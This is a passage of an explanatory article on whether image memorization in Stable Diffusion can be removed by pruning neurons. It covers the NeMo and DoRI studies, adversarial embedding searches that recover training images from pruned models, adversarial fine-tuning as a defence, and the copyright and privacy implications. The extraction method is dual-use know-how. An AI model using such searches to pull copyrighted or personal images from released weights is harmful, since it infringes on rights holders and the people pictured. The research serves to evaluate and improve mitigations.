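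Di and colleagues also measured the quality of images generated from the memorized captions. Q-Align, a program that rates image quality, scored the intact model's images 4.02, NeMo's 3.63 and NeMo-C's 3.52. Some of this drop may reflect the loss of the copies, many of which reproduce professional photographs. Di and colleagues then tried turning NeMo-C's neurons down to a fifth of their strength instead of to zero. This barely raised a second quality score, from 0.586 to 0.590, and lowered the mitigation score from 0.83 to 0.80.

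These results suggest that the few neurons responsible for verbatim copies can be pruned with little harm to the model, but they give less assurance about pruning the much larger set responsible for template copies.

False positives would add to the damage. NeMo wrongly returned neurons for 58 of 500 ordinary captions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reported that only about one in 3,700 heavily duplicated captions yielded a training image. At those rates, a developer who ran NeMo on such captions without first checking them for copying would get about 430 false alarms for every real case. The false alarms would lead the developer to prune far more neurons than the real cases would.

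## Is the image gone from the model, and what follows for copyright and privacy?

Switching off the neurons NeMo finds stops most copies when somebody types the original caption. The model may have lost the image, or only the route from that caption to the image. *Finding DoRI* (short for "Discovery of Retained Images"), a follow-up to *Finding NeMo* by the same team and Antoni Kowalczuk, tested this. The title of its first version, from July 2025, described memorization as "less local than assumed". The team changed this to "not local" for ICML 2026.

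### Searching for another way in

The U-Net receives a prompt as a text embedding, but an embedding does not have to come from text. Anyone who has the weights can feed the network any list of numbers of the right size. Kowalczuk and colleagues use this to search for an adversarial embedding, one that makes the pruned model produce a chosen training image. They leave the pruned weights alone, start from the embedding $y$ of the original caption, and improve it step by step:

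$$y^{(i+1)} = y^{(i)} - \eta\,\nabla_{y}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y^{(i)})\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the training image with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The search reduces the same error that training does, but it changes the embedding instead of the network. Each step uses new noise and a new time step $t$, so the embedding has to work from any seed. As before, the researchers count an image as recovered if at least one of ten generated pictures is a copy of it.

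They ran the search on models pruned with NeMo and with Wanda. Chavhan and colleagues adapted Wanda, originally a method for shrinking language models, to memorization in 2024. It scores each weight in certain fully connected layers by multiplying the weight by the strength of its input, compares the scores with those for an empty prompt, and removes the top 1%. The table shows the share of verbatim images recovered, with a control group of ordinary training images.

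| Search steps | After NeMo | After Wanda | Ordinary images, intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original caption) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

After 50 steps, the standard setting, the copies from the NeMo-pruned model are as close to the training images as the intact model's copies (median similarity of 0.91 against 0.90). Since a single step brings back 73%, NeMo seems to block little more than the caption's exact embedding.

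The search also works from random starting points, where 50 steps recover 99% of the images after NeMo and 78% after Wanda. However, the recovery rates reported for NeMo at 10, 25 and 50 steps are identical for random and caption starts, even though the rates after one step are very different (0% and 73%). One set of figures may be a copying error.

For template captions, Kowalczuk and colleagues used their version of the foreground measure. The search recovered a copied foreground for 35% of the captions after pruning with NeMo and 24% after pruning with Wanda, compared with 7% for ordinary images. Both rates for the pruned models exceed the intact model's 14% with the original captions, because the search targets one particular training image.

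### Would more pruning help?

After pruning the model, Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for a new embedding, ran NeMo on it, and pruned again. By the fourth round, pruning stopped every copy from the latest embedding, but a new search still recovered 99% of the images, and the figure was the same after five rounds. In some cases NeMo could no longer find any responsible neurons, although the embedding still produced the copy.

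Wanda does better when it removes more weights, but the model's pictures get worse:

| Weights removed | Images recovered in 50 steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

At 10%, the model also gets worse at drawing the subjects of the memorized images. Its pictures for paraphrased captions match the text less well and look very different from the intact model's.

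### Can the search force out any image?

The main objection to DoRI is that a long enough search can make the model produce almost any image. An embedding consists of 59,136 numbers, while the compressed picture inside Stable Diffusion has only 16,384, so the embedding is large enough to encode a picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this by running 1,000 search steps for each of 100 COCO photographs, and they got near-perfect copies of all of them.

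They reply that memorized images come back much sooner. In the intact model, verbatim images need around 10 steps and ordinary photographs around 500. Pictures that the model itself had generated from ordinary captions, which should be the easiest non-memorized images to find again, took about 200. The cap of 50 steps is meant to separate memorized images from the rest.

They looked for a more principled limit and did not find one. The embeddings of real captions all have a length (L2 norm) of about 250, so they tried restricting the search to the range that text can reach. The search still found ordinary images, but it took 2,000 steps, and 10,000 under a tighter limit.

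The test therefore measures how easily an image can be reached, and the cutoff between "still there" and "gone" depends on how the test is calibrated. The cutoff hardly matters for NeMo, because images can be recovered from the pruned model about as easily as from the intact one. The result for Wanda is less clear. Recovery takes noticeably more steps, so the pruning did make the images harder to reach, but 73% is still far above the 2% for ordinary images. The control searches ran on the intact model, and running them on the pruned models would have given a closer comparison.

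### The case against locality

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further, arguing from the embeddings, activations and weights that memorization is not located in any small part of the model.

Researchers ran 100 searches for input embeddings that would reproduce one memorized image, each from a random starting point. All succeeded within 50 steps, and the resulting embeddings were even further apart than the starting points. Another 100 searches from ordinary captions gave the same result. A developer therefore cannot prevent the image from being generated by blocking one region of the input space. The searches are weaker evidence about where the network stores the image, because many different inputs could still lead to the same few weights.

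They then compared the activations from these 100 embeddings with those from the captions of 100 different memorized images. If every trigger for one image worked through the same neurons, the first group of activations should be much more alike than the second. In the value layers, the two groups were about equally varied. But a value layer only multiplies the embedding by a matrix, so embeddings that are far apart will usually produce activations that are far apart, and this result largely repeats the previous one. In layers that work on the picture directly, activations differed more between different images than between triggers for the same image, especially deeper in the network. The triggers may start by activating different neurons and then produce more similar activations in later layers.

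Finally, they ran NeMo and Wanda on pairs of embeddings for the same image and measured the overlap between the selected weights, which is the number in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. NeMo's high overlap is weaker evidence for locality than it appears, partly because the measure counts a layer as full agreement when NeMo selects nothing there, which happened in three of the seven layers. The overlap was also about as high between different images as between triggers for the same image, so the selected weights are hardly specific to any one image.

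The two pruning methods also point to different layers, since Wanda succeeds in fully connected layers, where Hintersdorf and colleagues had seen no sign of memorization. The copying evidently depends on several parts of the network, and a developer can interrupt it in more than one place.

The follow-up fits the 2024 paper's description of its neurons as triggers, but it refutes the paper's conclusion that companies could release pruned models "without additional safeguards to prevent memorization".

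### A few attention heads

Another 2026 study, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, again suggests that memorization is localized. Lian and colleagues compare the attention patterns produced by a prompt and by an empty prompt in each head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. When the prompt is memorized, the two patterns differ unusually strongly in a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers.

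Suppressing the three strongest heads in each of these layers lowers the mean similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16. Suppressing the three weakest has almost no effect, and suppressing three random heads has a moderate effect. The first four layers matter most, but applying the method to the other twelve instead also lowers similarity, to 0.22. The pictures then match their prompts much less well.

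The selected heads contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo finds, and 77% of those in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has eight heads per layer, so three heads chosen at random would contain 37.5% of a layer's neurons on average. The overlap in the first four layers is about twice what chance would give, so the two methods do agree, but the agreement is much less striking than the raw percentages.

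Lian and colleagues did not test adversarial embeddings. Their results, like NeMo's before DoRI, show where the original captions take effect. These findings and DoRI's can both be right, because memorized captions may act through a small group of early units while the ability to draw the image is spread more widely.

### Retraining the whole model

As a remedy, Kowalczuk and colleagues propose adversarial fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights of the U-Net:

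1. They generate substitute pictures from the memorized captions with NeMo's neurons switched off. These show a similar subject without copying the training image.
2. In each round of training, they run the DoRI search to find an embedding that still brings out the memorized image, starting from the caption in one round and from random numbers in the next.
3. They train the model to produce the substitutes in response to that embedding, and mix in ordinary images and captions so that it keeps its general ability.

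After five rounds, a 50-step search from the original captions recovered 2% of the verbatim images, the same rate as for ordinary images. When three existing methods for making a model forget images or concepts were put to the same test, the search recovered between 39% and 98%.

The 2% recovery rate depends on the strength of the search. A 100-step search from a random start recovered 29% of the images. Using 100-step searches during training as well reduced this to 5%. The defence seems to work best against searches no stronger than those used in its training, so a developer cannot treat a low recovery rate as proof that an image is gone.

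FID improved from 14.44 to 13.61, but other measures show some loss of quality. In the PickScore comparison, the fine-tuned model had an average rank of 3.19, behind both the intact model and NeMo. After further training on 80,000 ordinary images, its average rank improved to 2.74, ahead of NeMo, and 3% of the memorized images were recoverable.

The researchers estimate the running time in seconds as $20N + 10EN$, for $N$ images and $E$ rounds. For 112 images and five rounds, this is a little over two hours on one data-centre graphics card, compared with about half an hour for NeMo. That is practical for a developer and takes far less computing than training a new model.

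They also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes only restricted changes to the weights, and could still recover images after 50 rounds. They took this as further evidence that memorization is spread across the model. But they applied LoRA to all the fully connected and convolutional layers, so its failure may have more to do with the kind of change it allows than with where the images are stored.

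The results also hold for Stable Diffusion v2.0, at least on a small sample. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorized prompts in that model, but the follow-up identified 32 using captions from Webster's collection.

| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Copied from original caption | Recovered in 50 steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100% | not tested | 15.21 |
| NeMo | 6% | 100% | 15.35 |
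| Wanda | 0% | 53% | 16.79 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0% | 6% | 16.01 |

This time fine-tuning made FID slightly worse. With 32 images, 6% is two images.

### Hosted services and released weights

Users of a hosted service can type prompts but cannot feed in embeddings. Kowalczuk and colleagues also searched for text prompts that would make the pruned models reproduce the images, and found none. Blocking or pruning for known captions may therefore be enough on such a service, although the search could have missed a prompt that works. The company still needs a list of those captions.

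DoRI's inventors consider misuse unlikely because it requires full access to the model, but anyone has that access when the weights are public, as they are for Stable Diffusion. A more important limit is that the search needs the training image, so nobody can use it to discover a photograph they have never seen. Someone who has the photograph might use DoRI to show that it was in the training data, or pass the embedding on to somebody who lacks the picture.

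Courts have differed on whether a model's weights can contain a copy. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce the copyright works. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" point. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorized by a language model were reproduced in its parameters. That was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal.

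Neither case was about pruning, so applying them to NeMo is a matter of inference. Under the English court's reasoning, hiding an image could be enough, since the weights would not be a copy in the first place. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a hidden image might still be a copy. But the lyrics in that case came out in response to simple prompts, and a court might treat a search that starts from the image itself differently.

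Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board did not discuss DoRI, but its test suggests that a developer who releases a pruned model could not show the model is anonymous by trying the original captions alone. Whether DoRI is a means "reasonably likely" to be used is debatable, because the person running it must already have the photograph.
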